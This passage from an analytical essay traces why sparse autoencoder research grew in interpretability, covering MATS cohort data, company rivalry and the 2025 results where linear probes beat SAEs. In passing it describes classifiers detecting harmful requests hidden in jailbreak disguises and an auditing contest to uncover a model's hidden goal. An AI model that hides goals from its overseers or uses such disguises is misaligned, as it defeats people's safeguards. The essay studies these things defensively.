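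| Cohort | Scholars or fellows | Interpretability's share | Basis of the share |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | about 20% | Final projects, mechanistic interpretability only |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 52% | Presentations featuring interpretability |
| Summer 2024 | – | 35% | Planned share of scholars' research |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 23% | Scholars, by their mentor's track |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 15% | Posters |
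| Winter 2026 | 87 | 31% | Posters |
| Summer 2026 | about 120 | 24% | Groups doing experimental research, without Nanda's |

The rows have different bases, so comparing them is risky. An organiser later put interpretability's share of scholars' research in winter 2023–24 at 44%, which is probably a better starting point than 52% for judging the decline. The share had still roughly halved a year later, which MATS describes as a deliberate rebalancing.

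The organisers of MATS, a training programme, shaped its range of research through their choice of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 scholars in total, but the programme had room for about 80. MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose mentors, mentors choose scholars, and scholars often choose their own projects. Twelve advisers rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10, mostly within their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and accepted some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research.

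Five of the twelve advisers worked on mechanistic interpretability, but MATS accepted only 7 of 24 applicants (29%) from the interpretability track, compared with 11 of 18 (61%) from oversight and control. The advisers therefore do not appear to have used the programme to enlarge mechanistic interpretability.

Interpretability's share of MATS posters rose again in winter 2026, but this does not show a return to sparse autoencoders. MATS (2025) listed 71 posters for its summer cohort, 11 of them in interpretability, and only one of those 11 mentioned sparse autoencoders in its title or summary. In winter 2026, 17 of the 54 posters were in interpretability. MATS (2026) describes several of these as tests of whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, which is a separate line of research from sparse autoencoders.

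The figures for summer 2026 come from an unsigned website that analyses the programme's selection data. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied, and for the first time a central review decided who could apply to particular mentors. Another page on the site, *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026), counts 604 applicants to interpretability groups, 627 to control and oversight, and 699 to evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with some people applying to more than one kind. These figures need some caution because the page's summary contradicts its table on one point and the page leaves out Nanda's popular group. They suggest that interpretability was no longer the obvious first choice for newcomers.

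This history is evidence against the idea that MATS drove the SAE agenda after 2024. The number of SAE papers kept rising in 2025 and 2026, while MATS, the largest alignment fellowship, gave interpretability a smaller share of its places than in early 2024. People MATS had trained earlier wrote some of those papers, but universities were also taking up the method, and its growth no longer depended on MATS favouring it.

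### How far one programme can shift a field

A simple calculation shows how much MATS could have changed the field if it had not rebalanced. Suppose that 125 of the 500 technical researchers, or 25%, work on interpretability. MATS then runs four cohorts of 60 over two years, 80% of the scholars stay in the field, and 52% of those who stay work on interpretability. Nobody else joins or leaves. The number of new researchers is:

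4 × 60 × 0.8 = 192

About 100 of them work on interpretability, so its share becomes:

(125 + 100) ÷ (500 + 192) ≈ 32%

The field of 500 and the cohorts of about 60 match the organisers' figures, and 52% is the share of presentations in one real cohort. The 125 and the 80% are assumptions, although 78% of the alumni who answered the 2024 survey were working on alignment. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those who had left may have been less likely to reply. A later survey, described in *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), doesn't resolve this, because participation was voluntary and its table and summary give different figures for how many worked at AI safety organisations. The result depends little on the 80%, since the share would still rise to 31% if only 60% of scholars stayed.

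The result depends much more on the programme's own mix. If 23% of scholars worked in interpretability, as in winter 2024–25, interpretability's share of the field would fall slightly, to 24%. A programme of this size moves the field towards its own mix, and a few more or fewer interpretability places in each cohort add up.

The calculation may also overstate MATS's effect, because scholars might have made some of the same choices anyway. Among scholars who joined in winter 2023–24, 37% expected that without MATS they would still have been doing alignment research that winter, with or without a mentor. The organisers reported in 2024 that interpretability attracted the most interest from applicants and prospective mentors. If 40% of the new researchers would have chosen interpretability even in a programme with no preference for it, the share would have reached 29%, and MATS's preference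 would explain only about three of the seven extra percentage points. Nobody has asked scholars what they would have studied under a different mentor, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

These figures cover interpretability as a whole, so the effect on SAEs could have been stronger or weaker. The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues already listed MATS among its affiliations, so the programme helped start the agenda as well as enlarge it.

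### REMIX, and the critics who came through MATS

If training programmes were enough to make an agenda grow, REMIX should have been one of the clearest successes. Redwood Research, a non-profit in Berkeley, ran the programme in the winter of 2022–23 and brought in a few dozen people to study the internal workings of language models in parallel. They used causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations. If an explanation claims that part of a network doesn't matter for some behaviour, the researcher replaces the activations there with ones from other inputs and checks whether the behaviour changes.

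REMIX had many of the same advantages as later SAE projects, including small models, short projects and experienced supervisors. But Redwood moved away from interpretability during 2023 and was publishing on AI control by the end of the year. Far fewer people ever worked on causal scrubbing than later worked on SAEs. Some REMIX participants may have continued with interpretability elsewhere, so the programme could have added people to the field even though Redwood left it. Still, REMIX counts against the idea that a burst of training creates a lasting agenda by itself, and it shows that an organisation can invest heavily in training people for one approach and then abandon it.

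MATS also supported rivals to SAEs. One mentor told the organisers that the programme's biggest effect had been the whole line of work on steering vectors, the simpler technique used in the GPT-2-XL wedding experiment, along with the research on the network that looked for cheese in a maze.

MATS scholars also produced some of the best-known criticism of SAEs. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels worked on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the detailed comparison with probes, under Nanda. Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann questioned in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) whether SAEs find a network's basic features. Fellowship projects need to end in a paper, and a careful negative result can serve as well as a positive one. The incentive to publish therefore encourages work on a popular method more than it encourages findings that support the method.

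Free tools also made this criticism easier. Kantamneni and Engels could test SAEs from Gemma Scope on more than a hundred datasets without training their own. They could also be fairly sure that a poor result wasn't due to a beginner's mistake in training, because Google DeepMind had trained the SAEs.

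## The view that company hiring and rivalry drove the growth

AI companies trained the largest sparse autoencoders (SAEs), released some of them for free, and employed many of the researchers who supervised newcomers. If the companies supported this work for their own reasons, such as hiring or competing with rivals, much of the growth in SAE research would have happened whether or not SAEs were useful.

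People who suspect that company hiring and rivalry drove the growth point to different motives. Companies may want better products, staff they can move to other work, a responsible image, or whatever their competitors have. A company that funds a method because it improves products is responding to merit, though not the kind that matters for alignment. If the company funds the method to look responsible, the method only needs to impress people.

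Companies published a lot of interpretability research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback and 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability. Another 10 were about robustness, meaning how well models cope with unusual inputs, and none were about AI control.

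These figures may overstate interpretability's share of company research. Delaney and colleagues note that companies can publish interpretability work fairly safely, while some robustness research could help people defeat a model's safeguards. Suppose companies publish 90% of their interpretability projects and 60% of the rest:

19 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 21 interpretability projects

61 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 102 other projects

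21 ÷ (21 + 102) ≈ 17%

The publication rates are invented, but even 17% would be a large share for research that no company was yet selling.

### Commercial use

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* suggests that interpretability may have grown for a reason similar to the one behind the space race, which took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Similarly, researchers who can see inside a model might notice where its calculations are inefficient, or measure its abilities more accurately, and companies could use both to build stronger products. Idealistic researchers would then be speeding up the development of the systems they feared, and companies would have good reason to encourage them.

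The post's technical example is Hyena, a 2023 language model design. An ordinary transformer compares every token in a text with the others, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation for that step. Hyena avoids this quadrupling, and its designers said that benchmarks from mechanistic interpretability had informed their design.

One commenter under the post replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to AI capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter also thought a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good. Hyena also came out before the first full SAE papers, so it is weak evidence about whether companies expected SAEs to improve their products.

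Another commenter thought the benefit could be less direct. Olah's explanations had shaped how many people think about deep learning, and a good textbook can improve a field's research even if nobody can trace a particular result to it. But the first commenter pointed out that companies that respond closely to incentives tend to neglect such benefits, because they are widely spread and hard to attribute. Commercial pressure would then produce too little interpretability research, not too much. The reply was that successful companies often have leaders who make investments that pay off only years later. That may be true, but it makes the commercial explanation very hard to test, because almost any spending could be a long-term investment.

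Another commenter agreed that companies do much of their safety work for commercial reasons, but doubted that mechanistic interpretability got much more money because of its direct commercial value. The commenter relied on personal experience and gave no figures, but the count by Delaney and colleagues offers some support. Training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful, and it had the most papers from the companies, as one would expect if they chose topics for commercial reasons. But robustness also makes products more reliable, and it had only about half as many papers as interpretability.

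Amodei has said much the same about his own company. In a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said that interpretability had gone three or four years without a commercial application and still had none, although Anthropic was running some early trials. He had a reason to stress this, since paying for unprofitable research makes a company look principled, but he would also have wanted to advertise a useful product if Anthropic had one.

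By April 2025 Amodei's message had changed. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries where customers need explanations. Mortgage lending is one example, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He also wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

Goodfire is a San Francisco company founded in 2024, whose early products let customers inspect and adjust SAE features in open models. *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the funding Goodfire received from Anthropic as Anthropic's first investment of this kind. Goodfire announced funding rounds of $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026, when investors valued it at $1.25 billion.

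Venture investors expect a return, so their money is better evidence of commercial hopes than anything a research team publishes. But they had invested only $7 million of the $207 million, or about 3%, by the end of 2024, when SAEs were already popular. The two larger rounds also came after Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that SAEs had performed worse than linear probes in a test on harmful requests. Investors may have given that result little weight, or they may have been paying for a different use of SAEs. Goodfire had worked with the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, on a model of DNA, where scientists hope to find patterns that nobody can name in advance. A probe cannot find such patterns, so an investor who cared about them could reasonably have ignored DeepMind's result.

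Commercial hopes may therefore have helped to sustain the agenda from 2025 onwards, but they came too late to explain the surge in 2024.

### Careers and the skills companies want

Companies might also benefit from the researchers' skills. Someone who spends a year on interpretability learns to run language models, process large amounts of data and train networks, all of which resembles ordinary machine learning engineering. One commenter on the rocket post thought this was the main commercial incentive behind the field, and that many young alignment researchers chose interpretability partly because it would also help them get well-paid engineering jobs.

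An invented example shows how strong this attraction could be. A student has a 30% chance of getting a job in AI safety, which she values at 100. If she fails after studying interpretability, she can take an engineering job that she values at 80. If she fails after studying a more philosophical alignment problem, her next best job is worth 40 to her. The average values are:

interpretability: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86

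the philosophical problem: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58

Working on the philosophical problem would have to give her a 77% chance of a safety job to be as attractive. This result does not depend on which research is more useful, so career prospects of this kind drive an agenda's growth independently of the evidence for it.

Safety jobs are hard to get. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, another forum post, draws on 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, and attributes very selective hiring to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise newcomers. The interviews covered AI safety as a whole and not people's reasons for choosing interpretability, but a good alternative career matters more when most applicants are rejected.

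The commenter also made a stronger claim, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported interpretability internships and fellowships because they knew how to judge the work and expected some recruits to move to capabilities research. The commenter who had doubted the commercial funding also doubted this, at least for Google DeepMind. That commenter thought nobody hiring for its interpretability team saw recruits as future capabilities staff, but found the motive plausible for junior posts at Anthropic. The first commenter then defended a narrower claim, that Google DeepMind would be less willing to let its employees spend time on mentoring if the students' papers did not impress machine learning researchers.

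The narrower version is easier to believe because it doesn't require anyone to have a plan. A manager who respects a paper may approve the time spent on it without thinking about recruitment. However, neither commenter produced hiring records, and a third asked whether the cause might run the other way. People who already have engineering experience may choose interpretability because it suits them, not because it could lead to an engineering job.

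At least one researcher who left mechanistic interpretability doubted that it had taught him the skills companies want. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) wrote that he was more interested in a model's goals and beliefs than in how it stores a particular fact. In notes he cut from the essay, he wrote that he was not sure mechanistic interpretability had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. He had learned to avoid fooling himself and to get quickly to a first result worth sharing, usually a single graph. Tan also thought that SAE work done outside a large company was unlikely to interest anyone beyond mechanistic interpretability.

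He stressed that this was one person's experience. It still counts against the career explanation, especially for SAEs, because students outside the companies wrote many of the papers on them. But newcomers choose a topic before they know what it will teach them. An interpretability paper can also help an applicant who learned few transferable skills, if employers treat it as a sign of general ability, much as they treat a difficult degree. Asking former interpretability researchers what jobs they took, and their employers why they hired them, would test the career explanation better than his account does.

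Job advertisements show that companies wanted people for interpretability itself. Anthropic listed open roles in April 2024, and a year later Amodei invited research scientists and engineers to apply to the interpretability team. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on others to join an approach that included much work outside mechanistic interpretability. That approach would have suited a good general researcher better than someone who knew only how to train SAEs.

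Companies rarely publish how many people work on these teams, so the advertisements are not enough to tell how fast the teams grew. Anthropic's figure of 17 people in April 2024 is unusually precise. Not everyone who ran such a team wanted more applicants in the field. Introducing his 2025 interview with Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's team, Wiblin listed among its topics why mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research. That fits poorly with the idea that Google DeepMind supported the field mainly to enlarge its pool of recruits.

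### Reputation and safety washing

Several readers thought the rocket analogy got the history wrong. One pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles. A similar amount went to spacecraft, which would be little use as weapons, and NASA often started from rockets the military had already designed. Another thought the American government had paid for the moon landings mainly to convince neutral countries that its system was superior. If so, interpretability is better compared to research that companies fund for prestige.

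Delaney and colleagues expected a good reputation for safety to help companies attract talented staff and customers, and cited surveys in which most people were worried about AI. Governments were also considering rules that would require companies to explain important decisions made by AI. Research that appears to explain how AI models work appeals to all these audiences, and most of them cannot tell whether an SAE has outperformed a probe.

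Casper's suspicion of safety washing came partly from the way Anthropic released its interpretability papers. In a series of posts, the company and its employees announced a breakthrough and said the model was even more interpretable than they had expected, then added that more progress was needed. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also coincided with a *New York Times* article, which Casper thought Anthropic had arranged, although he found the article's criticism helpful. Anthropic did not submit these papers to peer review. Casper believed reviewers would have caught problems, such as that the papers did not discuss earlier studies in which convincing interpretations had turned out to be illusions.

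Casper also knew that members of the team had heard the complaint about missing baselines and had kept publishing striking examples. A company that mainly wanted publicity would do this, because a comparison with a simpler method can only make a striking example less impressive. But researchers who found the examples scientifically interesting might do the same, and Casper did not think SAE research was entirely misguided.

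The publicity is good evidence that Anthropic used interpretability to improve its image, but weaker evidence that it funded the work for that reason. The founders made interpretability central to the company in 2021, when few customers or officials had heard of the field. They also funded years of expensive research before they had anything to show the public.

Reputation may have mattered more once the programme existed. At the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, an interviewer asked Amodei in 2025 how he would answer a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of putting its mission first was marketing (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). His first example was interpretability, which Anthropic had funded for about four years without commercial value and had published for others to use. He may have been entirely sincere, but a company that offers a research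 programme as proof of its principles will be embarrassed to cancel it, whatever the results.

### Three releases in ten weeks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released very large SAE projects in the summer of 2024:

| Date | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Anthropic | SAEs for a one-layer model |
| 24 April 2024 | Google DeepMind | A paper on an improved type of SAE |
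| 21 May 2024 | Anthropic | SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet |
| 6 June 2024 | OpenAI | An SAE for GPT-4 |
| 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma Scope |

The last three came within 71 days, which could suggest that the companies were copying each other.

They could have had good reason to, even if SAEs were useless. Suppose two companies compete for recruits who are worth 10 in total, and many of these recruits like interpretability. If both companies have an interpretability team, or neither does, each attracts recruits worth 5. If only one has a team, it attracts 8 and its rival attracts 2. A team costs 2. One company's gain is then:

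| | Rival has no team | Rival has a team |
|---|---:|---:|
| It has no team | 5 | 2 |
| It has a team | 8 − 2 = 6 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

Each company does better with a team whether or not its rival has one, so both start one. They end up with 3 each instead of the 5 each they would have had with no teams, which leaves them worse off unless the research turns out to be useful. The numbers are invented, but the incentive depends only on what recruits find attractive.

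On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei described how hiring and rivalry helped spread interpretability research. He said interpretability often drew people to Anthropic, and he encouraged them to tell the companies they had turned down that this was why. Other companies soon had interpretability teams too, some because the research had inspired them and others because they worried about looking less responsible than their competitors. Anthropic lost an advantage, but he welcomed this as part of a "race to the top", in which companies push each other to behave better.

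This is the clearest statement of motive from a company's leader, but Amodei was describing his competitors' motives and had an interest in presenting Anthropic as the leader. He named no company that had copied Anthropic. Olah had worked on interpretability at Google and then OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, so neither company needed to learn about the subject from Anthropic. Amodei was also talking about interpretability teams in general, so a company could have matched Anthropic's image with a team that studied probes.

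The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind projects must have overlapped, so the dates do not support a simple story of copying either. OpenAI published its paper 16 days after Anthropic's May paper, far too little time to plan the project, train an SAE with 16 million latents and study how the results changed with scale. Google DeepMind had published its improved SAE a month before Anthropic's paper. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had discovered the use of SAEs "in parallel with others".

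The more likely trigger was Anthropic's paper of October 2023, which gave other researchers evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were promising and showed their employers that a competitor was getting credit for them. Both would have led to more SAE projects some months later. Suppose that three such releases within ten weeks had a 60% chance of happening if rivalry was the main cause, and a 50% chance if the companies were responding to the same evidence. Seeing the releases would multiply the odds in favour of rivalry by only 1.2.

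Rivalry may have affected the announcements more than the research. When Anthropic's results came out, Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) quoted the company's claim to "the first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial language model. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) stated that earlier work had not been shown to scale well and that OpenAI's methods scaled better. OpenAI may have written this before it saw Anthropic's paper. OpenAI said it aimed to monitor and steer models and eventually make them more trustworthy, and it released code that competitors could use.

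OpenAI had a particular reason to want good news about safety that month. Gao and colleagues state that the paper came from its Superalignment team, which the company had disbanded in May. Willison (2024), in *6th June 2024*, noted that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month. Leike had announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic to continue the team's mission. Companies were clearly competing for safety researchers, but the SAE work began before these departures, so these events can at most explain when OpenAI published it.

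The events of 2025 are more informative than the releases because the companies stopped moving together. AI Frontiers contrasted Google DeepMind's cutback in SAE work in March with Amodei's call in April for more work on interpretability. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI by name to spend more on it, and told competitors to invest too if they did not want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage. Google DeepMind's team cut back because SAEs had performed badly, even though its most prominent rival was expanding. That would be surprising if fear of falling behind had been the main reason for its SAE work.

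Google's team turned to other methods but kept working on interpretability, so Google could still offer recruits a place on an interpretability team and show the public that it took safety seriously. Rivalry may help explain why several companies had such teams, but it does not explain why all three chose SAEs in 2024.

A commenter on the rocket post explained such choices less dramatically, saying that before a line of research has produced strong practical results, a company's decision to fund it depends largely on what its research leaders like and whether good people are free to do the work. Nanda had worked under Olah at Anthropic before he led the team at Google DeepMind, so the leaders of the work at two of the three companies had learned to think about neural networks in much the same way.

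## How the field responded when the results turned negative

In early 2025 several groups published results that made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look much less useful than their supporters had hoped. How researchers responded helps test the explanations for the agenda's growth. Those who had taken up SAEs because of the evidence should have cut back or changed direction when the evidence got worse. Those who had come for the free tools, the supervisors or the manageable projects had less reason to stop, because these were still available after SAEs did worse than a simpler method.

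### Good scores from random networks

Much of the early case for SAEs was that people and language models could describe the directions SAEs find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good descriptions depend on anything the model has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of about the same size, which left networks that could not predict text. They trained SAEs on the original and randomized models and had a language model describe 100 directions from each SAE. A language model then read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the direction.

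In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks largely overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance. A random network therefore seems to preserve enough of its input's structure for an SAE to find describable directions. For example, "Tuesday" normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a direction that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about days.

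The trained networks did differ in that directions in their later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. The SAEs were picking up something the models had learned, but the usual score did not measure it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that automated descriptions were still poor, and did not think the result seriously undermined SAEs. Heap and colleagues also found a wider gap between trained and random networks in small models, so the score may have been more informative for the models researchers studied first than for the larger ones that followed.

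A year later, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. They started each dictionary direction at random and let training turn it by at most 37 degrees. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on four common measures:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE kept near its random start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the activations' variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
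| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the fact-editing test, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Trained directions did do better on the behaviour-editing test that Shi and colleagues report.

A limit of 37 degrees still leaves an SAE a lot of room to learn. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it by turning that far. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing score to about 0.6. But scores for detecting a concept from one latent barely fell, and at one setting both kinds of SAE scored 0.70. The dictionaries had more than 70,000 latents, so a few were likely to line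 up with any simple concept by chance. High scores on that test were therefore poor evidence that training had found the model's own features.

In the same researchers' test on synthetic data, some SAEs did much better than the headline figure of 9%. The researchers mixed 3,200 known features into activations of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three SAE designs recovered 7–9% of them, almost all common ones. The fourth design, which keeps the k largest entries as OpenAI's SAE did, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues said they were criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging the method itself.

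### Probes and SAEs on 113 tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested a more practical question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including the linear probe, on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE classifier, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear classifier on those alone.

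"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" simulated a practitioner who tries every available method on one set of examples, picks the best, and uses it on new examples. It compared the results with and without sparse autoencoders (SAEs) among the options. An extra option can make the results worse, because a method may win the trial by luck and do badly afterwards. With plenty of good data, the practitioner picked an SAE for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without SAEs.

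The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data was poor. They reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Neither change gave SAEs an advantage on average. They also flipped up to half the labels and tried test examples that differed systematically from the training examples. Here the practitioner's trial would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE classifier directly with a linear probe, which did better on average.

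In English text, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.99, meaning that a random example with the phrase had a 99% chance of scoring above a random example without it. On a French translation of the text, the AUC fell to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. The latent had seemed to represent the concept of a living room, but it responded mainly to the English words.

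The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. In October 2024, an Anthropic team reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers that used each latent's highest value anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAEs did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the competing probes used only the activation at the end of the text. Once the researchers added probes that could also use the whole text, the SAEs' share fell to 8.7%.

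Across eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024, performance on these tasks rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers still called their study a single data point and conceded that even a perfect list of a model's features might give a classifier only a small advantage.

SAEs also did worse than other methods at steering a model's output. *Position* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who tested whether a model could work each of 500 concepts into a fluent, relevant answer. Asking the model to mention the concept worked better than turning up an SAE latent, and so did fine-tuning. Golden Gate Claude was not compared with these methods.

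### Harmful requests in new disguises

Google DeepMind's test in March 2025 covered only one task, detecting harmful intent, though it is important for safety. Smith and colleagues guessed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence. A classifier restricted to a few SAE latents might pick out those concepts, while a linear probe, which uses every entry of the activation, could more easily learn accidental features of the training examples.

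They trained their classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, such as asking it to play a role. Some of the harmless ones looked harmful, like a prompt that quotes a dangerous request and asks how many words it contains. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking disguises that were not in the training data.

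The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and more than 0.999 on new kinds. The best single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse when the disguises changed, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

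To find out whether the SAEs were losing information, the team trained linear probes on both the original activations and the SAEs' reconstructions of them. Using the reconstructions lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones, so the SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly on new prompts. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 pair in 1,000, and lowering its AUC by 0.048 raises that to about 1 in 20.

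SAEs had helped the linear probe succeed, however. While preparing the data, the team noticed an SAE latent for question marks that separated the two groups of prompts very well, because only the harmless ones contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks and would probably have done worse on the new prompts.

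### An older and cheaper method

Linear probes, the winning method, were already years old. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites a 2016 paper for their use on neural networks, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes significantly predate mechanistic interpretability. He thought they were cheap enough for a company to use every time a model runs. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 SAE paper on the Pythia models, later found at Anthropic that probes worked well on some of the most capable models, including for detecting requests that could help with biological weapons or cybercrime.

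Nanda warned that people would probably be more impressed by his team's near-perfect result than they should be. Users have had few chances to attack a probe that a company relies on, and probes may do worse once users try. But this warning applies to SAE classifiers too, so it does not explain why researchers had paid so much more attention to SAEs.

A commenter on DeepMind's post recalled comparing simple methods at MATS in 2023, just as SAEs were taking off. Linear probes had been good at classification. Subtracting the average activation for one group of examples from the average for another had worked well both for classifying text and for changing a model's behaviour. These results appeared only as one figure in a longer paper, and in hindsight the commenter thought they had deserved more attention.

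A demanding comparison needed SAEs for a fairly capable model, and these only became freely available in the summer of 2024, but everything else it needed already existed. The long wait for such a comparison is easier to explain by what researchers found interesting than by any technical obstacle.

### Did the probing tests measure the right thing?

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat a linear probe, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. If they don't, that counts against interpretability in general, at least for this kind of task. He had never thought there was a strong reason to expect interpretability to help with such tasks.

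Smith and colleagues at DeepMind partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a probe. The model's concept of harm might also differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the prompts. A probe learns the labellers' concept directly, so an SAE could do worse because it had correctly found the model's concept instead. Another commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it refuses a request.

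Marks considered it fairer to let a person read the descriptions of the latents and remove irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to use gender as a clue. They removed the latents related to gender without needing examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones.

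Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance to each of three tasks, and the researchers dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than the SAE classifiers had lost when the data changed. The result is weak evidence against Marks's proposal because it covers so few tasks.

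Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Researchers had also found many defects in SAEs, and the few practical successes seemed contrived or involved only discovery. But he thought the size of the gap mattered because it meant either that SAEs had missed the relevant concept or that harmful intent was not a real concept for the model. Both possibilities would be bad news for anyone trying to detect harmful requests.

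Marks is right that the probing tests cannot show that SAEs describe a model badly. But many people had joined the agenda hoping that SAEs would be useful, and his alternative explanation for the failure gives them no more reason to stay. Marks had always treated SAEs as a rough way of grouping activations, but he came to recognise that many others had expected a complete and accurate account of a model's concepts, and he conceded that those people probably did need to revise their views substantially.

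### Finding concepts nobody has named

The best practical result for SAEs was still Anthropic's contest to find a model's hidden goal. Most teams eventually found it, but Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE won easily. That team's only member in New York finished before its West Coast members had started work. The West Coast members then formed a separate team, which did less well, so the winner's skill may have mattered as much as the SAE.

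This result also became less impressive when compared with a stronger baseline. Marks, who had worked on the contest, reported that semantic search did well too. Semantic search finds passages similar in meaning to a query, even if they use different words, so an investigator can use it to search a model's training data without examining the model. The SAE may well have helped the winner, but finding that particular goal did not require one if the investigator had access to the training data.

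Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues released *Position* in 2025 and presented it at a major machine learning conference in 2026. The paper offers a way to reconcile the good and bad results for SAEs. They do worse than other methods when the concept is already known, as in detecting harmful requests or making a model talk about a bridge, but do better when the task is to discover which concepts matter.

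For example, Movva and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the text, picked the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The descriptions became hypotheses, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. More of these hypotheses held up statistically than ones produced by topic models or by asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Researchers could also check each hypothesis by labelling the headlines for the concept, so an unreliable latent would do limited harm, whereas in detection or steering it would damage the result directly.

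Another example is closer to alignment. Anthropic researchers gave a model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found a latent for "rabbit" active before the model began the next line. The model ended that line with "rabbit", which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by changing the activations. Someone could have trained a probe for "rabbit", but only after guessing which word to look for.

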